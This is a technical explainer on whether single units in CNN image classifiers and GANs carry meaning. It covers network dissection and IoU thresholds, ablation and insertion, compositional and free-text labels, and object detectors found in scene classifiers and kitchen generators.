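# Whether single units in image classifiers and GANs carry meaning, and how training data shapes what they stand for

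## What a unit is, and three things "meaning" could claim

Image classifiers and image generators are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each turn one array of numbers into the next. A classifier turns a picture into a category, such as "kitchen" or "tiger shark", and a generator turns random numbers into a picture. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their numbers are the outputs of individual *units*. Since the early 2010s, researchers have reported single units that respond to faces, trees or airplanes, although nobody labelled those things for the network. They disagree about how to interpret such units, and the photographs in the training set strongly influence which ones appear.

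Most of the founding experiments date from 2014 to 2020. They used networks such as AlexNet (a classifier from 2012), VGG-16 (a deeper successor) and Progressive GAN (a generator from 2018), none of which is state of the art in 2026.

### From an image to a class

The classifiers are convolutional networks. A colour image enters as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, and the first layer slides a set of small filters, which are patches of learned weights, over that grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, producing a map with one number per position. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had 96 filters in its first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. After filtering, a layer sets negative values to zero and may then "pool" the map, shrinking it by keeping only the largest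 value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer does the same to the whole stack of maps below it. Near the end are fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every number in the previous layer, and a last step converts the scores into one probability per class.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the correct label, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this on a million images or more. The labels assign meanings to the output units but not to the hidden units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?* that each of the 1,000 units in AlexNet's last layer codes for one category.

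A unit in a convolutional layer is one filter and the map it produces. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so all the numbers in the map measure the same pattern in different places, and researchers count them as one unit. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map, or 196 numbers per image. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single number. The value of unit $u$ on image $x$ at position $p$ is its *activation*, $a_u(x,p)$. Many papers use "neuron", "filter", "channel" or "feature map" for much the same thing.

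Units deeper in the network depend on larger parts of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this by covering small patches of an image, one at a time, and recording how much a unit's activation changed. In a scene classifier with AlexNet's architecture, the region that affected a unit's activation was about 18 pixels wide after the first pooling step, enough for an edge or a colour, and about 72 pixels wide after the last, enough for a lamp.

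### From a random vector to an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other without human labels. The generator learns to make images that the second network classifies as training images, while the second network learns to tell the two apart.

Progressive GAN, the generator in most of the experiments on units, starts from a vector of 512 random numbers and passes it through 15 convolutional layers. The maps begin at 4 by 4 and double in width and height several times until the last layer outputs a 256 by 256 pixel colour image. A unit is again one channel. The layer researchers call layer4, for instance, has 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 map.

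A unit in a classifier responds to an existing picture, whereas a unit in a generator activates before the picture exists and helps to make it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit in a kitchen generator that is active where lamp shades appear. The unit cannot be detecting lamp shades, because none exist yet when it activates. To label a generator unit, a researcher has to generate the finished image and compare it with the unit's activation map.

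Cutting the generator in two at some layer makes this precise. Write $z$ for the random vector, $r$ for all the activations at that layer and $x$ for the image:

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r).$$

The later layers compute the image from $r$ alone, so $r$ must contain the information that there will be a tree on the left. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore ask how the layer carries information about trees, rather than whether it does. The tree might depend mainly on a few units at its position, or on all 512 at once. A classifier's layers may not contain such information, since they can discard whatever the class labels do not require.

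The same cut gives the two standard interventions. *Ablation* forces a chosen set of units $U$ to zero at chosen positions $P$ and leaves everything else in the layer alone. *Insertion* forces them to a high constant $k$ instead:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = f(0,\ r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{inserted}} = f(k,\ r_{\text{rest}}).$$

If trees vanish from the first image and appear in the second, the units in $U$ cause trees. The choice of $k$ varies. In *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched on door units by setting them to their average activation at places where doors occur. The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues set $k$ to the level that a unit exceeds at only 1% of positions. Ablation also works in a classifier, but there is no output image to inspect, so the experimenter measures how much accuracy drops on each class, without retraining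 the network.

### Training images and probe images

Three collections of photographs come up repeatedly. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.28 million pictures, each showing one main object, in 1,000 object classes. Places has pictures of whole scenes labelled by type of place, such as kitchen or coast; one version has 205 classes and another has 365. LSUN has very large sets of pictures, each covering a single scene category, including 2.21 million pictures of kitchens and 1.26 million of church exteriors. A GAN typically trains on one such set.

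These are training images, and they shape the weights and hence the units. To find out what a trained unit responds to, researchers run the network on *probe images*, in which a person or program has marked where each concept appears. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a probe collection called Broden from five existing datasets, with most examples marked pixel by pixel for objects, parts, materials and colours. Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 fully annotated scene photographs that had no duplicates in their training set. For a generator, the probe images are the pictures it produces, and a separate segmentation network marks objects such as trees and windows in them.

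A unit's label depends on both the training images, which determine the pattern the unit responds to, and the probe images, which supply the possible names. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a unit is meaningless.

### Three claims

Suppose a researcher announces that some unit "means" tree. That could assert any of the following:

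1. **Match.** The unit's activity coincides with trees: strong where there are trees, weak elsewhere.
2. **Use.** The network uses the unit in a way that fits the concept of a tree.
3. **Basis.** Single units, this one included, are a better basis for explaining the layer than other directions in it.

A hypothetical tree unit in a scene classifier might activate strongly on oaks, palms and snowy firs across thousands of probe images, and seldom on anything else. It would then score well on overlap with tree regions, and the match claim would hold. But that score doesn't measure how the later layers use the unit. Its outgoing weights could be close to zero, in which case ablating it would leave every prediction unchanged. The unit could also matter for the wrong classes. If ablating it reduced accuracy on hotel rooms but not on forests, the network would be using the unit, but not in the way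 its tree label suggests.

Zeiler and Fergus found a hint of such a gap. They slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded how the activity of the strongest map in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class changed with the square's position. For a dog with a ball, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. For a car, the map responded most to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the map responded most to human faces, but the classification depended on a dog. Three photographs are only an illustration, and covering part of a picture affects every unit that responds to that part, not just the one under study. Ablation is a cleaner test because it changes the unit without changing the picture.

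In a generator, the same gap appears as correlation without causation. A unit might be active wherever a tree is about to appear while other units cause the tree to be drawn. A milder version occurs in the kitchen generator of the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues, where the activation of one window unit predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished image will contain a large window. The generator also makes images with windows while that unit is inactive, so windows do not require it, whatever it contributes. Because a match does not establish causation, *GAN Dissection* first looks for matching units and then intervenes on sets of units. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey, still describes the method in those two phases. For classifiers, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise treats a unit's contribution to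 accuracy separately from whether the unit matches a concept.

Now let the imagined tree unit pass this test as well, so that ablating it ruins the network's accuracy on forests and spares hotel rooms. The basis claim can still fail. A *direction* in a layer is a weighted combination of its units. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its weight, the activation along direction $v$ is

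$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. It is easy to construct a layer in which a direction does what no unit can. Give it two units, and let trees produce the activations (3, 3), cars (3, 0) and clouds (0, 3). One unit confuses trees with cars and the other confuses trees with clouds, but the sum of the two is 6 for trees and 3 for everything else. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this sort of confusion, units that respond to several unrelated things, as one of the main reasons to prefer directions over individual neurons.

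The imagined tree unit has no such defect, but it still might not be special. To test this, researchers could draw random weights for all the units in its layer and see which images activate the weighted combination most strongly. If random combinations match recognisable concepts as often as units do, then the tree unit is one of countless directions that would have worked as well, and researchers look at units only because they are easy to look at. A harder test is to compare the unit with a direction whose weights were fitted to pick out trees, which might do so better than the unit does, bare winter trees included. Units might do better than random directions and still do worse than fitted ones, so it matters which comparison a paper has made. The basis claim concerns the whole layer, so studying the tree unit alone can't settle it.

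### Why the question arose

Neuroscientists have long speculated about "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether similar neurons could arise in an artificial network trained without labels. They trained a network with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 other images. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When they retrained the network without the frames in which a program had found faces, the best neuron scored only 72.5%, an early sign that the training images determine what a unit can come to stand for. Zeiler and Fergus later published feature maps for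 dog faces, birds' legs and keyboards, and Zhou and colleagues reported units for objects in a network trained only with scene labels.

All of this is evidence of match, but the early objection was to the basis claim. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) argued that random combinations of units look just as meaningful as the units themselves, which would make a face neuron real but unremarkable. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) objected instead that even if the ten images that excite a unit most are all cats, one still does not know how it responds to other cats. The paper scored AlexNet-type units on whole sets of labelled objects and found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, a simple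 classifier needed 30 to 40 units to reach 90% of the performance it had with all 256.

Three years later, Network Dissection restated the dispute as a choice between two hypotheses. The first is that recognisable concepts appear in most directions of a layer, which is why units show them. The second is that such directions are rare and training lines them up with the units.

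## When a unit counts as a detector of a concept

To decide between those two hypotheses, one has to count the units in a layer that match a concept, which requires a rule for what counts as a match. Before 2017, researchers mostly looked at the images that activate a unit most and wrote down what those images had in common. That is slow in a network with thousands of units, and two people may see different things in the same images. Bau and colleagues replaced this inspection with a calculation called network dissection. They treat each unit as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing in a photograph, and score its outlines against outlines that people drew. The score is evidence only for the claim that the unit matches a concept.

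### The procedure

In the 2017 version, the researcher takes a trained network, leaves its weights alone, and does the following for each unit $u$:

1. Run every probe image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $t_u$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge the unit's coarse map to the size of the annotated photograph, interpolating between neighbouring values, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $t_u$. The marked region, $M_u(x)$, is where the unit "fires".
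4. For every concept $c$, compare $M_u(x)$ with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the annotation $c$, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers.
5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The areas are summed over the images before the division:

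$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit that outlines trees well in ten pictures but also activates across a thousand pictures without trees therefore gets a low score for "tree". The sums include only images annotated for the category $c$ belongs to, because some of the source datasets label textures, for instance, but not objects. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally large activations gain no advantage. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts its units detect, so ten airplane detectors add only one to the count. They call this the number of unique detectors.

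The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues kept the 4% cut-off but counted a unit as firing at its top 1% of positions instead of its top 0.5%. It also replaced the human annotators with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel of a picture to a category.

### Where the names come from

Broden, the dataset that Bau and colleagues built for the 2017 version of the method, has 1,197 concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the method, lists 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear under more than one category.) One pixel can have several labels. For example, if a source dataset marks a black patch as "left front cat leg", Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black".

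Broden has an average of 59,250 sample images per colour but only 38 per scene category. Its scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so they don't show where in an image a texture appears.

Zhou and colleagues give examples of concepts that Broden's labels miss. Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool would score badly on "chair" because it doesn't respond to the rest of the chair. The choice of probe images can also bias comparisons between networks.

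A segmentation network lets researchers score units on photographs that nobody has annotated. The one in the 2020 study can mark 335 kinds of object, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, though many of the "parts" are just the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. Its labels are less accurate than annotations. Its mean IoU is 54.2% for materials but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. A unit's score therefore measures its agreement with a network that makes mistakes, and even a perfect airplane unit would score lower if the segmentation network missed some airplanes.

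### The threshold for generators

*GAN Dissection* came between these two versions and set the threshold differently. Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold $t_{u,c}$ for each pairing of a unit with a concept. Write $A_t$ for the yes-or-no question of whether the unit's enlarged map exceeds $t$ at a pixel, and $S_c$ for whether the pixel belongs to the concept. Then

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(A_t;\,S_c)}{H(A_t,\,S_c)}.$$

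The numerator is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to one question reduces uncertainty about the other. The denominator is joint entropy, the total uncertainty in the pair of answers. The ratio is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate set of images to avoid tuning it on the data used for the score.

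Under this rule, the size of a unit's region can vary with the concept. If sofas fill a large part of living-room pictures, the threshold for "sofa" can drop until the unit's region is about as large as the sofas. One unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These scores are not comparable with those from classifiers, where the threshold does not depend on the concept.

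Bau and colleagues also use a stricter test for counting a unit, which requires an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. If pixel accuracy means the share of pixels on which the two regions agree, the accuracy requirement matters only for concepts that cover a large part of the image, because a unit that never fires is already 99% accurate for a concept that covers 1% of it.

### What an IoU of 0.04 amounts to

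Suppose a unit fires on 1% of all pixels, a concept covers 0.2% of them, and the two overlap on 0.05%. The union is 1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15%, so the IoU is 0.05/1.15, or 0.043, and the unit counts as a detector. If the unit and the concept were unrelated, they would overlap on 1% of 0.2%, or 0.002% of pixels. The actual overlap is 25 times that. Yet 95% of the area where the unit fires is outside the concept, and the unit doesn't fire on three quarters of the concept's area.

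Both descriptions are correct. The match is far too strong to be a coincidence of area, but using the unit to find the concept would give the wrong answer 19 times out of 20, counted by pixel.

There is also a ceiling. Since the threshold fixes the area where a unit fires, the unit cannot cover a concept that is larger than this area. Let the concept cover 4% of pixels, and let the unit fire on 1% and never anywhere else. Its IoU is 1/4, or 0.25, although every pixel it marks is right. With the 2017 quota of 0.5%, the same flawless behaviour earns 0.125. In general, if the unit fires on a share $q$ of pixels and the concept covers a share $p$,

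$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}.$$

The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore lenient for some concepts and severe for others. With $q$ at 1%, simple arithmetic gives the following:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the firing area that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 4% | 0.25 | 19% |
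| 20% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 30% | 0.033 | out of reach |

So a unit can count as a detector of a small object while firing almost entirely on other things, and a unit for something as large as the sky might not count even if it fires only on sky. Rare concepts also have a maximum IoU, because the unit has to fire on a fixed share of pixels even when the concept covers fewer. This makes an IoU hard to interpret without knowing how much of the images the concept covers. The best airplane unit in the 2020 study, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, has an IoU of 9.0%, which would be nearly perfect if airplanes covered 0.1% of the pixels in the test images and mediocre if they covered 1%.

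Loosening the threshold would raise the ceiling for large concepts but change what the labels describe. Zhou and colleagues relabelled the units of a scene-trained AlexNet with thresholds from the top 0.25% of positions to the top 4%. The tightest thresholds found fewer objects. As the threshold loosened, more units received generic labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit was labelled as responding to paintings and another to horses, but at looser thresholds both were labelled as responding to the colour brown. Zhou and colleagues reasonably chose the tight threshold to see fine-grained selectivity. The label "horse" therefore describes only the strongest 0.5% of the unit's activations.

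### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues had paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, a rater saw fifteen images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the same units in writing for an earlier study. The raters were not told which were which.

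| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human-written labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the units in the second column, for which people had already found a description that others accepted. The 71% at conv5, the last convolutional layer, is a share of 194 units, not all 256.

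How well automatic labels compare with human-written ones depends on the kind of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units, against 90% of the human ones. On texture units the figures were 39% and 96%. On the 21 scene units the automatic labels did slightly better, 86% against 81%. Sometimes the two labels differ but both fit the unit's top images. For one conv4 unit, the procedure chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Choosing between them would require pictures of horizontal lines that aren't crosswalks, but the raters saw only images that activated the unit strongly.

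### Freiesleben's objections

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben is sceptical of these results. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he objects that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why. He adds that only a small fraction of the units pass even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, and that only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden have a matching unit. Some concepts, however, have too many, with up to 37 units in ResNet matching "airplane".

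His complaint about the low maximum loses some force because the quota limits how high a unit can score. Even a flawless unit with a quota of 0.5% would stay below 30% for any concept that covers more than about 1.7% of pixels. The segmentation network of the 2020 study, which was trained on labelled regions for this task, averages 23.4% on objects. His complaint about the cut-off is stronger, because the rule admits a unit with 95% of its firing area off the concept, and "detector" is a poor name for such a unit.

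Bau and colleagues partly anticipated the point in 2017, when they wrote that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors in each network but leaves the order of the networks stable. If so, their comparisons of networks do not depend on the choice of 0.04. But a stable ranking does not show that the label is right for a particular unit scoring 0.045, and most readers remember the individual labels.

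How many units match also depends on the vocabulary and on what one counts. Zhou and colleagues plot the number of *unique* detectors, which would count all 37 airplane units as one. A later measurement on a smaller ResNet, described below, gave a mean best IoU of 0.059 across a layer of 512 units. A mean doesn't show how many units pass the threshold, but this one suggests that more than a few do. Most of Broden's 1,197 concepts go unmatched, but this is less troubling because a network that classifies scenes has no obvious need for a unit for each one.

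The 37 airplane units are evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit. Zhou and colleagues observe that units with the same label respond to different visual appearances, both within one network and across networks. Each of the 37 could partly match airplanes without any of them being the network's single airplane unit. Freiesleben also requires that removing a unit should damage the network's handling of the concept, which concerns whether the network uses the unit for that concept rather than whether the unit matches it.

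### Labels longer than one word

A single word may not describe a unit well enough. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the thresholds, masks and IoU of network dissection but lets the label be a logical formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts from the single concepts that fit a unit best, extends each one with further concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

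Dissection labeled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length three reached 0.12, and one of length ten reached 0.17. The longest formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and the like, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the single word that fit best. Another unit matches "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

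The mean IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Some rise was inevitable, since the single concepts are still among the candidates and a long list joined by OR can fit an incoherent unit as well as a coherent one. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

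Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas that look like nonsense when read without the images. One is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These all have vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. A person therefore still had to look at the images to judge whether a formula was coherent.

Two papers from 2025 still rank labels by IoU but refine the search and the vocabulary. Mu and Andreas keep only ten candidates at each step, so they can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that always finds it, by splitting the IoU into the contributions of pixels that carry one concept and pixels that carry several. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed list of concepts with segmentation models that accept any word. In one of its comparisons, formulas had a mean IoU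 of 0.294 with human annotations and between 0.306 and 0.316 with five such models. The reported spreads are about 0.04, so these scores do not meaningfully differ, which suggests that researchers can do without hand-drawn masks with little loss in score.

### Labels in free text

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating labels, points out another limitation of methods that need a mask for every concept. They mainly suit convolutional units, because only these have a map to lay over the image. *Vision transformers*, a newer type of network, also contain units with one number per image. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method, handles both kinds of unit by averaging or otherwise pooling each convolutional map into a single number. This discards position, so a label only has to explain which images activate a unit, not where in the image it responds.

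Several methods since 2022 produce such labels in ordinary language. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, trains a network to describe the images that activate a unit most. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to find the phrase whose scores across many images best match the unit's activations. MAIA, by Shaham and colleagues, is a language-model agent that can run small experiments on a unit, such as generating pictures and observing the response, before it gives a description.

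Such labels are much easier to read than "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", but they also make it easier to give a description that reads well and is wrong. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied learned directions rather than single units. They labelled each direction in a common way, by showing the five images that activated it most to a model that can describe pictures. They compared this label with one from an intervention, in which they fed the network a blank white image, added the direction to its activations, and asked the model what it saw.

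Where the two labels differed most, the label from top images often named an animal while the intervention indicated the background. For example, a direction that seems to concern branches was labeled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images. Among the 300 most divergent cases in one of the two models, this happened 41.7% of the time when a heatmap showed where the direction was active, and only 6.3% when everything outside the active region was blacked out. Because these cases were the most extreme, the rates are weak evidence about labels in general. Labels from intervention alone were not fully reliable either, since pictures that Ferrando and colleagues generated from them activated the directions less reliably than pictures generated from the top-image labels. Combining the two sources produced the best labels.

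### Testing a label

We can treat a label as a prediction about which images will activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used this idea to compare 18 ways of scoring labels from 19 earlier studies. Its example is a unit that responds to pets. The test set has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate the unit.

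| Label | Share of activating images that show the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the activating images can measure only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Raters judged the network dissection labels this way in 2017, so their 71% is weak evidence of whether the labels were too broad.

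The second column has the opposite weakness. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests a label by using an image generator to make pictures of it and averaging the unit's activation over them. The averages are then rescaled so that the candidate label with the lowest average scores 0, the one with the highest scores 1, and the others fall between them in proportion.

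The test uses new pictures, so a unit cannot score well just because the concept often appeared beside something else in one collection. But pictures of dogs would activate the pet unit about as much as pictures of assorted pets, so "dog" would score near 1.

To find scores that catch both errors, Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks. One makes a concept too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The scores that failed included those based only on highly activating inputs and those that compare the average activation with and without the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement, but it counts in favour of network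 dissection that its basic measure, IoU, passed. Its cut-off and its decision to look only at the top of each unit's range remain open to objection.

Unlike IoU, correlation can use a unit's actual activations instead of a yes-or-no threshold. Weak activations matter because the next layer receives them too. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) criticises logical formulas for describing only the highest activations. A 2023 extension of these formulas had covered the lower ranges as well, but needed about 15 concepts per unit, which interact in ways that are hard to follow. The 2024 paper instead describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and judges the description by how well it predicts the unit's activations.

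Human raters can test labels across this wider range if researchers choose the images carefully. Showing raters every image would cost too much, and a random sample would contain few images that activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and corrects for this in the final score. This cuts the labelling cost by a factor of about 30. With other savings, the cost of a large study fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The study compared five leading methods for labelling vision units, and the weighted sums of *Linear Explanations* performed best by a sizeable margin. Other researchers skip the label and test whether people can predict a unit's response from example images alone.

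## Concept detectors in networks that were never given the concept

The units that attracted attention come from networks trained with labels only for places, or with no labels at all. An airplane unit would be unsurprising in a network trained to recognise airplanes.

### Objects in a scene classifier

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues studied a network with AlexNet's architecture that had been trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognize 205 types of place. It chose the right type for 50.0% of test images. None of its training labels named an object inside a scene.

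To see what the network's choices depended on, the researchers took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and deleted the outlined regions one at a time. At each step they deleted the region whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, stopping when the network misclassified what remained. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the bookstores and paintings in 81% of the art galleries. Walls are also large, and most were deleted, so the beds probably didn't remain just because deleting a large region removes more of the picture. The network therefore relied on beds to recognise bedrooms, though it could have done so without any single unit that responds to beds.

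Zhou and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the 60 images that most activated a single unit, with each image showing only the region that activated it. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and put the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The set also included three decoys that scored very low for the unit, and workers could not submit their answers unless they rejected them.

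A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. Precision was 96% for a "legs" unit, 84% for "lamps", 60% for "dinner table" and 54% for "shrubs". The study counted only units above 75%, which still allows up to 14 of 60 images not to fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Many themes in the early layers are colours or simple shapes, so a unit can pass without detecting any object. Objects and scenes were more common themes in the last convolutional layer, but 115 of its 256 units still detected no object.

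In the rest of that layer, several units often responded to the same kind of object. Fifteen responded to buildings, six to lamps, and nine to people. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, while the people units responded to people at different sizes or doing different things.

Precision on the top 60 images does not account for the objects a unit misses, so Zhou and colleagues also tested units on the annotated photographs, with uneven results. The bed unit had an average precision of 81.1% (100% would mean that it ranked every true case above every false one) and an IoU of 24.6%. The wardrobe unit's scores were 12.7% and 4.2%. The billiard table unit had an IoU of 3.2%, below the later study's 4% cut-off, though the two studies set their activation thresholds differently.

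### Airplanes in VGG-16

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues repeated the search in a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, with a segmentation network in place of the workers. Counting each concept once, however many units matched it, units in the last of the 13 convolutional layers matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Most of the object detectors appear only at the end of the network.

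The best-documented example is unit 150, which detects airplanes. Five of the 365 scene types involve aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Pictures of these places do not always contain an airplane, and no training label named one. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, whose photographs and categories are separate from those of Places365. They classified an image as an airplane if the unit's activation exceeded 23.4 anywhere in it. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other object classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing would score 50%.

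This is a strong result for a single unit that was never trained to detect airplanes, but it doesn't make the unit a usable detector at that threshold. Suppose the unit misses 14.4% of airplane images and wrongly flags 14.4% of all other images. With two airplane classes among 1,000 of equal size, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by more than 80 to 1.

The ImageNet test shows that the unit's match with airplanes carries over to new pictures, and the IoU of 9.0% shows that the unit is active at the airplane's position, not just somewhere in a picture of an airport. Neither test removes the things that usually accompany airplanes, so they could still contribute to the activation.

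### Kitchens, sofas and windows in generators

Bau and colleagues wondered whether object units depend on scene labels, which divide the visual world into hundreds of categories, so they looked for such units in a Progressive GAN that had learned to produce images of kitchens without any labels. In layer5, which has 512 units, they report 19 units specific to objects, 41 that match parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours.

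Detectors for parts are more common here than detectors for whole objects, the reverse of VGG-16. The segmentation network can label about four times as many parts as objects, which favors parts, but with the same vocabulary most of the classifier's detectors matched objects. The difference therefore probably comes from the networks being compared.

The two kinds of network also differ in which layers contain the concepts. The kitchen generator has most of its object and part units in the middle layers. *GAN Dissection* reports the same pattern in a generator of living rooms. In the output of the first convolutional layer, almost no units matched objects, apart from two biased towards the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours. This fits what each network has to produce. A classifier ends with a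 category, so it can keep object information until the last step. A generator starts from random numbers and ends with pixels, so its last layers have to specify the colour of each point.

The units match objects that vary in appearance, not just fixed patterns of pixels. The chair and oven units of the kitchen generator are active for chairs and ovens of many styles and colours. In a dining-room generator, a single unit is active for tables that differ in material, viewpoint and clutter.

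But a single unit is rarely the only one for its concept. Unit 314, the window unit with 78.2% accuracy, was inactive in many of the 800 kitchen images with large windows (more than 5% of the image) that Bau and colleagues tested. They suggest that other units could produce those windows. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 match sofas.

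Changes to how a GAN trains affect the number of matches. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. The second version gives the discriminator, the network that judges the images, statistics on how much a batch of images varies. This raised by more than 40% the number of different objects, parts and materials that units match. The third version also rescales the generator's activations at each position, which raised the number of matching units by 19%. Each version also produced more realistic images than the one before. A segmentation network trained on photographs probably recognises more objects in realistic pictures, so some of the increase could come from better measurement rather than a change in the units.

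### How far "without labels" is true

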